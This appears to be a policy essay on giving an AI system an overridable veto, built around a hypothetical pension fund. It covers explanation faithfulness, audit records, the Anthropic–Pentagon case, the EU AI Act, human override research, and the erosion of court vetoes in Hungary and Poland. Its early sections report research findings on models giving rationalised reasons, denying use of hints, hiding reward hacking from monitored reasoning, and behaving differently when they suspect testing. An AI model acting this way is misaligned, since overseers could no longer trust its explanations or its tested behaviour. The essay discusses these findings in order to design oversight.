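Models can also give misleading reasons without artificial hints. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues asked models pairs of questions such as whether one river is longer than another and whether the second is longer than the first. Some models answered "yes" to both and gave plausible reasoning for each answer. The researchers found this kind of rationalisation in 13% of pairs for GPT-4o mini, but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned before answering.

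Asking a model directly what influenced its answer isn't a reliable way to find out. *Reasoning Models Will Blatantly Lie About Their Reasoning* (Walden, 2026) found that models would deny having used a hint even when their answers showed that they had.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, got more encouraging results in 2025 when it repeated the hint experiment with hints that took several steps to use. The models nearly always wrote out those steps, because they needed them to reach the answer. So if the pension fund's AI finds that a seller has counted the same building twice in 3,000 pages of accounts, its written reasoning will probably show how it found the error. But a general bias against property, or towards whatever the mayor prefers, could affect its answer without appearing in that reasoning.

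The models in the 2025 experiments are now old, so their exact rates are a poor guide to those of current models. An operator can also make explanations less honest by accident. In another 2025 experiment, OpenAI researchers penalised a model whenever its reasoning mentioned cheating on programming tasks. The model kept cheating but learned not to write about it. Similarly, if an operator trained the fund's AI to give reasons that trustees liked, the AI might raise the same objections but give more agreeable reasons for them.

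### Testing a reason

The trustees can test the AI's explanation. If the AI objects that the seller counted a building twice, they can correct the accounts and run the review again. If the AI then withdraws its objection, the double counting was probably the reason. If it still objects, the explanation was wrong or incomplete. The operator could also change details that shouldn't matter, such as the seller's name, and see whether the answer changes.

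Some reasons are useful even if they didn't cause the objection. If the building does appear twice, the trustees should want to know. An appeal court can likewise examine a judge's argument without knowing the judge's private motives. A reason that people can check therefore works fairly well for appeals and criticism.

Predicting the AI's objections is harder, because a language model may treat two similar proposals differently, whereas judges are expected to follow earlier decisions. The fund could keep a file of the AI's past objections and require it to compare each new proposal with the closest ones. Trustees could then challenge inconsistencies, although the file might also lead the AI to repeat an early mistake.

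Models increasingly suspect when they are being tested, so an AI that does well in trials before its appointment may behave differently once it has a real veto. The fund could reduce this problem by having the AI review real proposals for a year without telling it whether its objections would count.

### Six records to keep

Suppose the AI blocks the property venture in March and a council committee investigates in September. By then the operator may have changed the model, its instructions or both. The committee would need six records:

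| Record | How the committee could use it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version | Run the review again, and compare the result with other versions |
| Full instructions | Check whether the operator steered the AI towards an answer |
| Every input, in the order the AI received it | Find missing, misleading or irrelevant documents |
| Results of repeated runs | See how close the decision was |
| A second model's opinion | Find the points on which a different system disagreed |
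| A log of changes and tests, with names and times | Find out who altered the system or tested drafts before the vote |

Developers regularly withdraw old models, so saving the version's name isn't enough. The contract should guarantee access to that version for as long as anyone can challenge a veto. Alternatively, the fund could use an open-weight model, whose files it can download and keep.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same papers can produce different answers. Suppose the AI has a 60% chance of objecting to the property venture in any single run. If the operator runs the model nine times and follows the majority, the chance of a veto rises to 73%. If the charter requires at least eight objections out of nine, the chance falls to 7%. The charter should therefore set the number of runs and the threshold in advance. Without a complete log, an operator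 could keep running the model until it gave the desired answer and report only that run.

The second model's role is similar to a dissenting judge's. It should come from a different developer and review the papers before it sees the first model's answer. If it agrees, that is only weak evidence that the first model is right, since both may have learned from similar data. If it disagrees, the trustees know which part of the objection to check. It shouldn't have its own veto, because the fund would lose more good proposals.

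None of these records shows what happened inside the model, but together they let a committee detect the most likely forms of manipulation. The operator could also guard against later tampering by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of each record on the day of the vote. This is a short code computed from a file, and even a small edit to the file changes the code. The committee can recompute the codes in September and compare them with the published ones, so the fund doesn't have to publish confidential papers in March.

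### Publishing the rules without helping people cheat

People who may face a veto need to know the rules, but some will use that knowledge to get a bad proposal through. The US Federal Reserve has faced this problem in its stress tests, which estimate whether large banks could survive a severe recession. It published the hypothetical recession but kept many details of its models secret, partly so that banks could not adjust their investments to suit the test. Banking groups sued in December 2024, arguing that they could not challenge requirements that were kept secret. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed publishing the models and inviting comments on them.

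Disclosing some rules does more harm than disclosing others. If the pension fund's AI may block only proposals that would leave the fund less than 90% funded, staff who avoid a veto by keeping the fund above 90% are doing what the council wants. The council should publish that rule in full, including how the percentage is calculated. But if the AI looks for fraud by checking for invoices just below the amount that needs a second signature, a dishonest seller who learned about the check could choose different amounts.

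The fund could therefore publish the grounds on which the AI may object, such as false accounts, but keep its detection methods confidential. After a veto, it should still give the trustees the specific invoices and explain what is wrong with them. An independent auditor should see the confidential methods in advance, because otherwise the operator could hide an improper rule among them.

Commercial secrecy is a weaker excuse for withholding information. The court in the *Loomis* case could not make the developer of the sentencing program COMPAS reveal how it worked, but a council that has not yet signed a contract can refuse to give a veto to any system whose supplier won't let an auditor inspect it.

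### Who could answer for what

Nobody can disgrace an AI by dismissing it or collect damages from it, but organisations can't avoid responsibility by blaming their software. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

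At the pension fund, people should answer for the parts of the process they control. The city council should answer for granting the veto and setting its scope. The trustees should answer for each decision to override an objection or let it stand, and for everything they approve. They can't excuse a bad investment by saying that the AI didn't object, because they still have a duty to examine the proposal. Company law already assumes the same of directors.

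The operator should answer for the choice of model, the instructions, the inputs and the records. If the AI blocked the venture because somebody uploaded last year's accounts, the operator is at fault. The developer never saw the accounts and should not have to defend that veto, but it should answer for hiding known defects, publishing misleading test results or changing the model without notice.

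A named official could sign for each veto on the operator's behalf. An official who can refuse to sign whenever the objection seems wrong becomes the real veto holder, but it is unfair to punish one who has to sign everything for a bad objection. The charter can avoid both problems by having the official certify only that the AI used the approved version, instructions and papers. The trustees, who can override the AI, then answer for the result.

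These duties mean little unless breaching them has consequences. The council can replace trustees, and the operator can discipline staff who hide documents. A contract can require the developer to pay if it secretly changes the model. General law may not fill the gaps. New EU rules on product liability, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product and let people claim without proving negligence. But they cover injury, damage to property and lost data, not profit a fund missed because an AI blocked a good investment.

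### Whoever can change the model holds the veto

If the mayor's staff can edit the AI's instructions, they control its veto. They could remove its objection to the property venture, or add a sentence that makes it block a project the mayor dislikes. The minutes would still attribute each decision to the AI.

A developer can do much the same through training. The developer probably doesn't know about one fund's property vote, so its influence is usually less targeted. But that influence affects every customer who uses the model and is harder to find than a sentence in the instructions. Politicians have long influenced courts by choosing the judges, but they can't change a judge's views after the appointment the way a developer can retrain a model already in use.

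Keeping a downloaded copy of the model protects the fund from unwanted updates by the developer. But it also lets the operator retrain the model, so control of the veto may only move from the developer to the operator. A safer arrangement would require two independent people to approve every change, and an auditor to check before each vote that the running system matches the approved one.

The charter should also stop the AI from reviewing proposals in which its developer or operator has a stake, such as renewing the AI's contract. The UN's experience suggests that interested parties should not enforce such a rule on themselves. The UN Charter requires Security Council members to abstain from some votes on disputes they are party to. Members often did so between 1946 and 1951, but Security Council Report finds that they hardly ever have since 1960. The pension fund's auditor, rather than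 the AI's operator, should decide when the AI has a conflict of interest.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The question of who controls a model after a customer starts using it has already reached the American courts. Anthropic let US national security agencies use its model Claude, but not for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the Pentagon in January 2026 to require AI contracts that allowed "any lawful use", and that Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk, and the department later ordered its removal within 180 days.

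The government argues that the armed forces can't rely on a system whose developer may limit what they do with it. In April, acting Attorney General Todd Blanche said that operational control belonged to the president and the department, "not a tech company", as MeriTalk reported. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, also argues that the military faces uncertainty when a supplier keeps control over the lawful uses of an essential AI system.

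Anthropic argues that it stated its restrictions openly and that the government punished it for its views, misused a national security law and bypassed the normal process for cancelling contracts. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge, ruled against the government over a parallel designation. She found no "articulable basis to believe that Anthropic would actually sabotage its model". Her order, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), describes the government's record as "slim".

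On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled two to one for the government. The majority accepted that Anthropic's influence over its models was a security risk. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports the finding that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make the model unreliable in military operations. The court also rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

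Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably grant it. For now, both the September ruling and Lin's ruling on the other designation stand.

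The case is about a developer's limits on a customer, not an AI that can block a group's decisions. But a council that gave an AI a veto would depend on the AI's developer in a similar way. Henderson's distinction between open restrictions and hidden interference would be useful to that council, because it could read an open restriction before signing the contract and choose another supplier if it disagreed, but couldn't do this with a restriction it didn't know about.

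The two judges in the majority also worried about unpredictability. At a hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Switching to another developer's model would not remove that concern.

### What the EU AI Act would require

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has no special rules for AI vetoes. Its main duties of oversight and explanation apply to "high-risk" uses, which include hiring and managing workers, deciding who receives essential public benefits, and assessing people's credit. An AI that could block staff promotions would be high-risk, but the same AI probably would not be if it could only block a pension fund's property investments.

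For high-risk uses, the Act would require much of what a good charter should contain anyway:

- The provider, usually the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, must design it to record events automatically and allow effective human oversight.
- The deployer, which is the organisation using the system, must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. It must also keep the logs it controls for at least six months.
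- The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard or reverse its output.

An absolute AI veto over promotions would be hard to reconcile with the last of these duties, because nobody at the organisation could reverse the result. A veto with a workable override might comply.

The Act can also make an operator responsible as a provider. If a fund gives a general chatbot a new, high-risk purpose, such as blocking promotions, the fund takes on the provider's duties. The chatbot's developer has had separate duties since August 2025, including giving technical information to companies that build on its model.

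Article 86 covers most kinds of high-risk AI system. If a decision based on one has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they have a right to an explanation. The deployer must explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. An employee whose promotion the AI blocked could probably use this right, but a trustee who lost the vote on the property venture could not.

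The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses described here, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). It is less clear whether the delay covers Article 86, which is in a different chapter of the Act but depends on the same list of high-risk uses.

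European data protection law already applies to some AI vetoes over individuals, including de facto ones. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's automated score can count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. So an organisation can't escape the rules just by having a person approve whatever the software recommends. In 2025 the court added that people are entitled to an understandable account of how such a system used their data, and that a complex formula is not enough. It suggested that it might be sufficient to explain how different data would have changed the result. If a company claims the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see.

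## Do people overrule a machine when they may, and do they accept its decisions?

The pension trustees' power to override their AI protects the fund only if they use it when the AI is wrong and not when it is right. Nobody seems to have studied this for an AI veto, but several governments have given officials software that recommends a decision and let them decide otherwise. The best field evidence comes from the 2010s and concerns simple tools that turned a fixed list of facts into a score and could not argue for it. It is therefore a better guide to how people behave than to how today's AI does.

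### How often do people overrule a machine?

In 2014 Polish job centres began using software to sort unemployed people into three "profiles" by their prospects of finding work. It scored 24 items, eight of them from existing records and most of the rest from an interview. The software put about a third of people in the third profile, which excluded them from nearly all the usual help, and they could not appeal. A counsellor could change the profile but had to type a reason, and the software displayed a warning that it recorded every change.

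The government designed the profiling tool to be advisory, but many clerks treated the computer as the final decision-maker, according to the researcher Jędrzej Niklas in HIIG's *Profiling von Arbeitslosen* (2018). *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, reports that counsellors changed only 0.58% of profiles, although 49.3% of counsellors had changed at least one.

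The 0.58% figure makes the counsellors look more obedient than they were, because they also chose which answers to enter. The software offered 22 reasons why someone might struggle to find work, and homelessness was not one of them. One counsellor ticked "too much competition" for people whom employers rejected for having no address. Some counsellors made sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score.

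Staff followed the tool even though 44% of them called it useless for their daily work in an official evaluation, according to GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019). Poland's Constitutional Court ruled in 2018 that the law behind the tool was unconstitutional, and the government dropped the tool a year later.

Other officials overrule software much more often. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes a study of American bail judges, who set the terms for release before trial. They followed a tool's recommendations 70% of the time. The review also warns that much of the research in this field is weak.

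### Can people tell when the machine is wrong?

A computer fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created an accidental test of whether people overrule a machine when they may. Staff at the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county began showing them a risk score from 1 to 20. The software marked the most worrying cases "mandatory", which meant staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. Because of the fault, some scores were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) worked out the correct scores and compared them with what staff did, using data on 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

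Staff investigated 66% of the cases that the software marked for mandatory investigation, but only 57% of those it marked by mistake. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of cases whose correct score was higher and around 30% of the others. They were probably noticing real danger, because social workers who then visited the families opened a case more than half the time when the score had been too low, and 15% of the time otherwise.

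This is encouraging, but staff still investigated most of the cases that the software had marked by mistake. A "correct" score was the one the tool would have produced from accurate inputs, and that score could still be wrong about a child's risk.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think two things helped. Staff could still see the correct information in the original records, and they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. It is not known whether people hired later would do as well. In a study published in 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked at experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, when they worked without it, they found them in 22.4%. The study was not a randomised trial, so something else may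 explain part of the fall. But trustees who let an AI check sellers' accounts for years might likewise lose the ability to notice when it is wrong.

Some people are also much better at overruling a machine than others. *Man and machine* describes a study of 62 bail judges in which about nine in ten did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, while a minority did better. The weaker judges were more likely to jail defendants with an address in another state, which is a poor predictor of misconduct. The better ones seemed to use relevant facts that the algorithm lacked. A court system can identify its better judges because each one decides thousands of cases, but a pension board can't identify its better trustees this way because they vote together on only a few objections a year.

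### Blame and time pressure

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses bail decisions in Kentucky to show how much a recommendation can matter even when it contains no new information. Before June 2011, judges could already see whether a tool rated a defendant's risk as low, moderate or high. A new policy then recommended that they not demand money bail from anyone rated low or moderate. The ratings were still calculated the same way, so the study could separate the effect of the advice from that of the prediction.

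Decisions not to demand money rose by about 50% for low- and moderate-risk defendants, using high-risk defendants as a comparison. The policy also required judges to consider the ratings, so part of this rise may have come from judges who had previously ignored them. Albright estimated that judges had already been using the ratings in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the other 20%, she attributed a 30–40% rise in lenient decisions in borderline cases to the recommendations alone. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors, whom judges could easily have recognised as low-risk without software.

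Albright's explanation is that the recommendation reduced the judges' liability. If a defendant commits a crime after release, a judge who followed the official advice can share the blame with whoever designed it. Trustees at the pension fund could likewise defend approving a bad venture by saying the AI didn't object, just as they can cite its objection to defend dropping a good one. A board with an AI veto might therefore take more risks with proposals the AI doesn't block.

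Public scrutiny can make people defer more to an algorithm. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* examines judges facing competitive elections. Just before an election, they became much more likely to follow the algorithm's recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and the rate of pretrial misconduct barely changed. Publishing each trustee's vote on an override could likewise make trustees defer more to an AI advisor.

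Recommendations do not necessarily transform a whole system. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) found that reforms using risk tools had little or no effect on incarceration rates in Kentucky and Virginia, and that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the advice. These findings are compatible with Albright's results, since a defendant who can pay bail goes free whether or not the judge requires it.

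Deference can also change over time. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) cites evidence that Virginia's judges at first changed their sentences in response to a risk tool but later relied on it less. At Google Ventures, by contrast, a machine's advice gradually became binding. A pension fund that checked its trustees' behaviour only in the first year could miss a change in either direction.

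Time pressure is a simpler reason to go along with software. In 2014, each Polish counsellor was responsible for an average of 234 unemployed people. Profiling interviews that December lasted an average of 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds per question if counsellors asked every question. Typing a reason for disagreeing would have taken up a good part of that time. Pension trustees make fewer decisions, but they might receive a complicated objection to a 3,000-page proposal an hour before they vote.

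### Overrides that bring bias back

People can also apply a neutral recommendation unevenly. In Kentucky, Albright found that judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk score.

In Allegheny County, staff were as willing to follow the tool for Black children as for white children, and the gap between the two groups' investigation rates narrowed slightly.

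Some uneven overrides are also defensible. If Virginia's judges had followed their tool strictly, young defendants would have received longer sentences relative to older ones. Young people reoffend more often, so a tool that measures only risk gives them higher scores, while many judges consider youth a reason for leniency. People should therefore ask for an explanation of an uneven pattern before deciding that it is bias. The pension trustees would find it harder than the judges to justify their pattern if they overrode the AI mostly for ventures run by the mayor's friends.

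### Advice from current AI models

Unlike those scores, a language model's answer can come with reasoning. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) studied people who made moral choices after seeing other people's answers, an AI's answers, or an AI's answers with its reasoning. In interviews, people who had seen only the AI's answers said they gave them little weight, and one called themselves "unquestionably superior to AI". Those who had also read its reasoning said they used it as a guide but felt the decision was entirely their own. If trustees react this way, asking them whether they defer to the AI won't reveal much about whether it has a de facto veto.

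Checking the AI's work may not protect people either. In two experiments in *Confirmation bias* (2025), participants judged answers from an AI that they knew was right most of the time. None of the methods tested made them more accurate overall, although seeing arguments for both answers helped when the AI was wrong. Participants who did their own research online became more confident in the AI's answers, including the incorrect ones.

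A second AI can help if it disagrees. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave people advice from panels of AIs on three tasks. Small panels improved accuracy more than a single AI did, but larger ones added no further improvement. When the AIs nearly all agreed, people relied on them too much. One dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform, while wide disagreement confused people. This supports showing the pension trustees a second model's opinion rather than adding five more.

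People sometimes give AI too little weight. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, ran a game with 2,234 participants in which any two of three players could agree on how to divide points and leave out the third. Some players were labelled as AI, though humans made every decision. In mixed groups, players with the AI label earned about 18% less per round. A veto would have prevented the others from leaving these players out, but players with the label received less even when all three agreed.

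*Competent but Rigid* (2023) studied a setting closer to a real committee, in which teachers graded essays in a group with an AI. All but one of the teachers thought the AI improved the group's decisions, and they found it more consistent and less swayed by personal relationships. But the AI remained a secondary member, partly because it could not follow the discussion as it developed.

There is still little evidence from real boards. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most work on overseeing AI either tests people on artificial tasks or is largely conceptual. Most of these studies also show people the AI's view before they commit to a decision. But an AI veto usually comes after the trustees have publicly backed a proposal, and pride might then make them more willing to override it than these experiments suggest.

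### Green's argument against relying on human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, examines 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. He argues that people are mostly unable to provide this oversight, and that the promise of it makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial systems. The promise also gives the public a false sense of security, he says, and lets agencies and suppliers blame the person who was supposed to catch the mistake. A supplier could answer complaints about the pension fund's AI by saying that the trustees were free to override it.

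Green was still raising practical problems with human oversight in 2025, when he told the Financial Times that overseers have many cases to review on "a tight schedule" (Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025)). Governments continue to rely on human oversight. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, finds it in both the White House's policy framework for AI and new state laws.

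Green proposes that institutions oversee the use of algorithms, in two stages. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all, with evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. The public would then be able to review the plan and reject it before the agency could go ahead.

The obvious objection to Green is that imperfect oversight in Allegheny County was much better than none, because nobody would have corrected for the faulty scores if the software had made the decisions alone. Green could answer that the county was lucky, since it had no evidence beforehand that its staff would notice such errors. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which grew out of a multidisciplinary research seminar, is more hopeful. It treats oversight as something to design and then evaluate, counting the mistakes that people introduce as well as those they catch. But like Green, it would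 require evidence that the people in charge can do the job.

If trustees never use their override, the AI has an absolute veto in practice. His argument therefore suggests that, before granting a veto that can be overridden, a council that would refuse to grant an absolute one should want evidence that the trustees will use their override.

### Do people accept decisions that involve AI?

Legitimacy in the descriptive sense concerns whether people accept a decision, so experiments can measure it. Starke and Lünich (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, asked 572 people about three ways to set the European Union's annual budget: politicians deciding alone, AI deciding alone, or politicians choosing among options that AI suggested. Participants considered decisions by politicians alone the most democratic, but they rated politicians with AI no differently from politicians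 without it on the fairness of the procedure and the quality of the result. They tended to see AI deciding alone as illegitimate.

Newer AI has not obviously changed this. In *With AI through the energy crisis*, Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026) asked 1,205 Germans about choosing sites for wind turbines, with or without AI support. Respondents again rated the human process slightly higher on whether citizens had a say, but their ratings of the procedure and results did not detectably differ. Describing energy supply as a matter of national security did not make people measurably keener on AI. In a Collective Intelligence Project survey of 1,040 people, respondents also preferred AI that helps people use their own judgement to AI that decides for them.

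One experiment suggests that people may not warm to an AI veto just because they have lived with it. Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv had either a human manager or an "AI boss" assign tasks to more than 1,500 workers, then asked the workers weeks later about AI in government. The experience had little effect on their views, but factual information about the technology could change them considerably (King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026)).

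None of these experiments tested a veto, and no other published experiment seems to have. An AI veto falls between the arrangements that Starke and Lünich compared, because people write the proposal and the AI can stop it. The public might see this as a shared decision if the trustees sometimes override the AI, and as a decision by the AI alone if they never do.

A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could have groups vote on the same proposals and randomly decide whether an AI's objection counts as a comment, a delay or a veto with an override. If they deliberately made some objections wrong, they could measure how well each group used its powers and how fair its members thought the result was.

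### Accepting a lost vote

Political scientists use the term "losers' consent" for the willingness of people who lose a vote to accept the result. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could increase it. They recruited 181 people in the United States to vote on three proposals, including a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour, and arranged for every participant to lose every vote.

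Before voting, about half of the participants had a 45-minute spoken interview with an AI about their lives and opinions. About half saw a display that placed other people along a line according to how strongly an AI predicted they would support the proposal. Participants could click on these people to hear them describe their experiences in their own voices. Some participants had both the interview and the display, and some had neither.

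The display raised trust in the decision by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of how the group had reached it by 0.77, both large effects. Its effect on people's willingness to abide by the result was smaller and less certain (0.34), and it didn't measurably change their opinions of the policies. The interview made people feel more heard, but among those who had already given one, the display raised trust by only about 0.18. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these participants felt more invested in the process and so reacted worse to losing.

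In follow-up conversations, participants asked for reasons, evidence that the count was real and a chance to vote again. One complained that the only explanation, that most people had supported the proposal, was "not a reason."

An AI veto would be harder to accept than the outcomes of the experiment, where the AI neither made nor blocked any decision and the losers could at least believe they were outnumbered. When an AI vetoes a proposal that the trustees have passed, the losers are the majority. They might find the veto easier to accept if they heard from pensioners who would have suffered if the venture failed.

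The researchers made everyone in the experiment lose by choosing which people appeared in the display, so that most seemed to oppose the participant's view. The display increased trust in a result that no real vote had produced. An operator could use equally moving testimony to win acceptance for a bad veto.

### Who should hold the override, and how should others check its use?

The Allegheny results support giving the override to people who can read the original papers and judge a proposal without the AI. At the pension fund this probably means the trustees, if they regularly practise judging old proposals with the AI switched off. Requiring four votes also stops the mayor's three trustees from overriding an objection on their own.

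The trustees should have to vote on every objection, including those they let stand. In Poland, only disagreement required a written reason, which made agreeing easier. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists several remedies, including requiring people to document their reasons whether they agree or disagree, and having them make their own judgement before they see the recommendation. The trustees could record that judgement privately, since people find it harder to back down from a position they have taken in public. The trustees would also need enough time to check the claims in each objection before voting on it.

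Counting overrides isn't enough to show whether trustees use them well. Suppose that two boards each receive 100 objections, 20 of which are wrong:

| | Wrong objections overridden | Sound objections overridden | Overall override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board A | 16 of 20 | 4 of 80 | 20% |
| Board B | 4 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 20% |

Board A is good at spotting the AI's mistakes. Board B would do just as well by overriding every fifth objection without reading it.

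The fund may never find out which objections were wrong, but an auditor could test the trustees in a practice session. They would vote on disguised old proposals, some with sound objections and others with objections the auditor had deliberately made wrong, much as the fault in Allegheny County introduced errors by accident. People may be more alert when they know it is an exercise, so the results would probably overstate how well the trustees spot wrong objections. The auditor should therefore also examine a sample of real objections that the trustees let stand, and check whether their overrides tend to benefit the same people.

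The fund should repeat the exercise every year, since Virginia's judges changed how much they relied on their tool. If the trustees can't tell wrong objections from sound ones even in the exercise, the override offers little protection, and the council should decide whether it would be willing to give the AI an absolute veto. If not, the AI should go back to giving advice.

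## How have earlier vetoes eroded?

A veto can fail because trustees can't use their override well, but it can also fail because a government undermines it or because it grows too strong. Governments have packed courts, refused to publish judgments, fired central bankers and closed a watchdog's office. Among the vetoes that grew too strong, one helped to destroy a country. Nearly all of these vetoes had some written safeguard. Lawyers and historians study these cases because something went wrong, so the cases show how vetoes fail but not how often.

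### Capture in Hungary

Until 2010 Hungary had an unusually powerful Constitutional Court. Anyone could ask it to review a law, even one that did not affect them, and parliament could not overturn its decisions. Petitions from citizens led it to abolish the death penalty. According to *Dismantling Constitutional Review in Hungary* (Halmai, 2018), a parliamentary committee with one member from each party nominated the judges, so a party with 20 seats had as much say over nominations as a party with 200. Two-thirds of all members of parliament then had to approve the nominees.

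In April 2010 the Fidesz party and its ally won 68% of the seats with about 53% of the vote. This was enough to approve judges and also enough to amend the constitution. They took control of the court in stages:

| Date | What the governing parties did |
|---|---|
| 2010 | Changed the nomination rules so that they could choose judges without the opposition, and filled two seats that had been vacant for two years |
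| October 2010 | Proposed removing most tax and budget laws from the court's jurisdiction, on the day it struck down one of their taxes |
| April 2011 | Adopted a new constitution that raised the number of judges from 11 to 15 and lengthened new judges' terms from 9 years to 12 |
| January 2012 | Ended the general right to petition, so that only the government, a quarter of members of parliament or the ombudsman could challenge a law that had not harmed them |
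| March 2013 | Wrote rules that the court had annulled into the constitution, and repealed the court's rulings from before 2012 |
| April 2013 | Elected another judge, so that judges chosen by the governing parties alone became a majority |

The tax took 98% of state employees' severance pay above 2 million forints, about $9,000. The government said its predecessor had used such payments to reward loyalists, but the tax also hit teachers and doctors with decades of service. After the court annulled it unanimously, parliament passed it again and extended it to payments from the previous five years. By then the court could review a tax only for breaches of a few rights, such as life and human dignity, which taxes seldom affect. In May 2011 the judges found that this one violated human dignity and annulled it again, which greatly shortened the period it covered retroactively.

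Two months later, most of the judges decided that they had no power to review the constitutional amendments. Halmai thinks this "signed the death sentence of judicial review", though he notes the objection that a braver ruling might not have saved the court. Fidesz had not yet appointed most of the judges at that point, so it weakened the court before gaining control of it.

The amendment of March 2013 made overriding the court routine. The Venice Commission (2013), which advises European governments on constitutional law, identified seven of the amendment's provisions as reactions to earlier rulings, on subjects from student grants to homelessness. Once a rule was in the constitution, the court could no longer find it unconstitutional.

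Hungarian officials replied that parliament had every right to amend the constitution and that Austria's parliament had also used amendments to get around its court. The commission accepted both points and called amendments an important counterweight to a constitutional court, but said that a government should use them in particular cases, after wide debate and with broad agreement. It added that Austria's court had kept some control, since it eventually annulled one such amendment. PACE, an assembly of members of European national parliaments, likewise objected that having two-thirds of the seats did not free a party from seeking consensus.

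There was a reasonable case for some of the changes. *Transformation of the Hungarian Constitutional Court* (2019) defends the end of the general right to petition and welcomes a new procedure that let people complain about how courts had applied the law to them. But it concludes that the court was losing its power because the governing parties kept responding to its rulings with amendments.

The main safeguard failed because it depended on no party winning two-thirds of the seats in parliament. A single election victory of that size let a party approve judges, add seats to the court and redefine the court's powers. A captured veto can also constrain later governments. Bánkuti and Scheppele point out in *Hungary's Illiberal Turn* that the new constitution let Fidesz put loyalists into long-term posts from which they could block future governments. Judges, for example, served 12-year terms,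 which covered three parliaments.

### Bypass in Poland

Poland's Law and Justice party won a majority in October 2015, but not the two-thirds it needed to amend the constitution. In *The Making of ‘Illiberal Constitutionalism’ with or without a New Constitution*, Halmai (2018) contrasts Hungary, which adopted a new constitution, with Poland, whose government passed laws that ignored the existing one.

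The dispute began with a mistake by Law and Justice's opponents. Just before the election, the outgoing parliament elected five judges to the Constitutional Tribunal, although two of the seats would not become vacant until after the new parliament had met. President Andrzej Duda, an ally of Law and Justice, refused to swear in any of the five. In December the new parliament elected five judges of its own, and Duda swore them in. The tribunal ruled that the old parliament had validly filled three of the seats, so three of the new judges had no seats to take.

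Later that month parliament raised the number of judges needed to hear a case from 9 to 13 and required a two-thirds majority for a ruling. The tribunal recognised only 12 judges, so under the new law it could not hear any case, including a challenge to the law itself. In March 2016 the 12 judges met anyway and struck the law down. The government then refused to print the judgment in the official journal, where Poland's constitution says the tribunal's judgments must appear to take effect.

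This override needed no votes. For two years after Poland adopted its constitution in 1997, parliament could reject some of the tribunal's judgments by a two-thirds majority, as the Venice Commission recounts. Law and Justice could not have reached that threshold in 2016, but leaving judgments out of the official journal took only an instruction to the staff who printed it. The safeguard failed because the constitution provided no way for a judgment to take effect without publication, and nobody had thought of publication, a clerical duty, as a decision.

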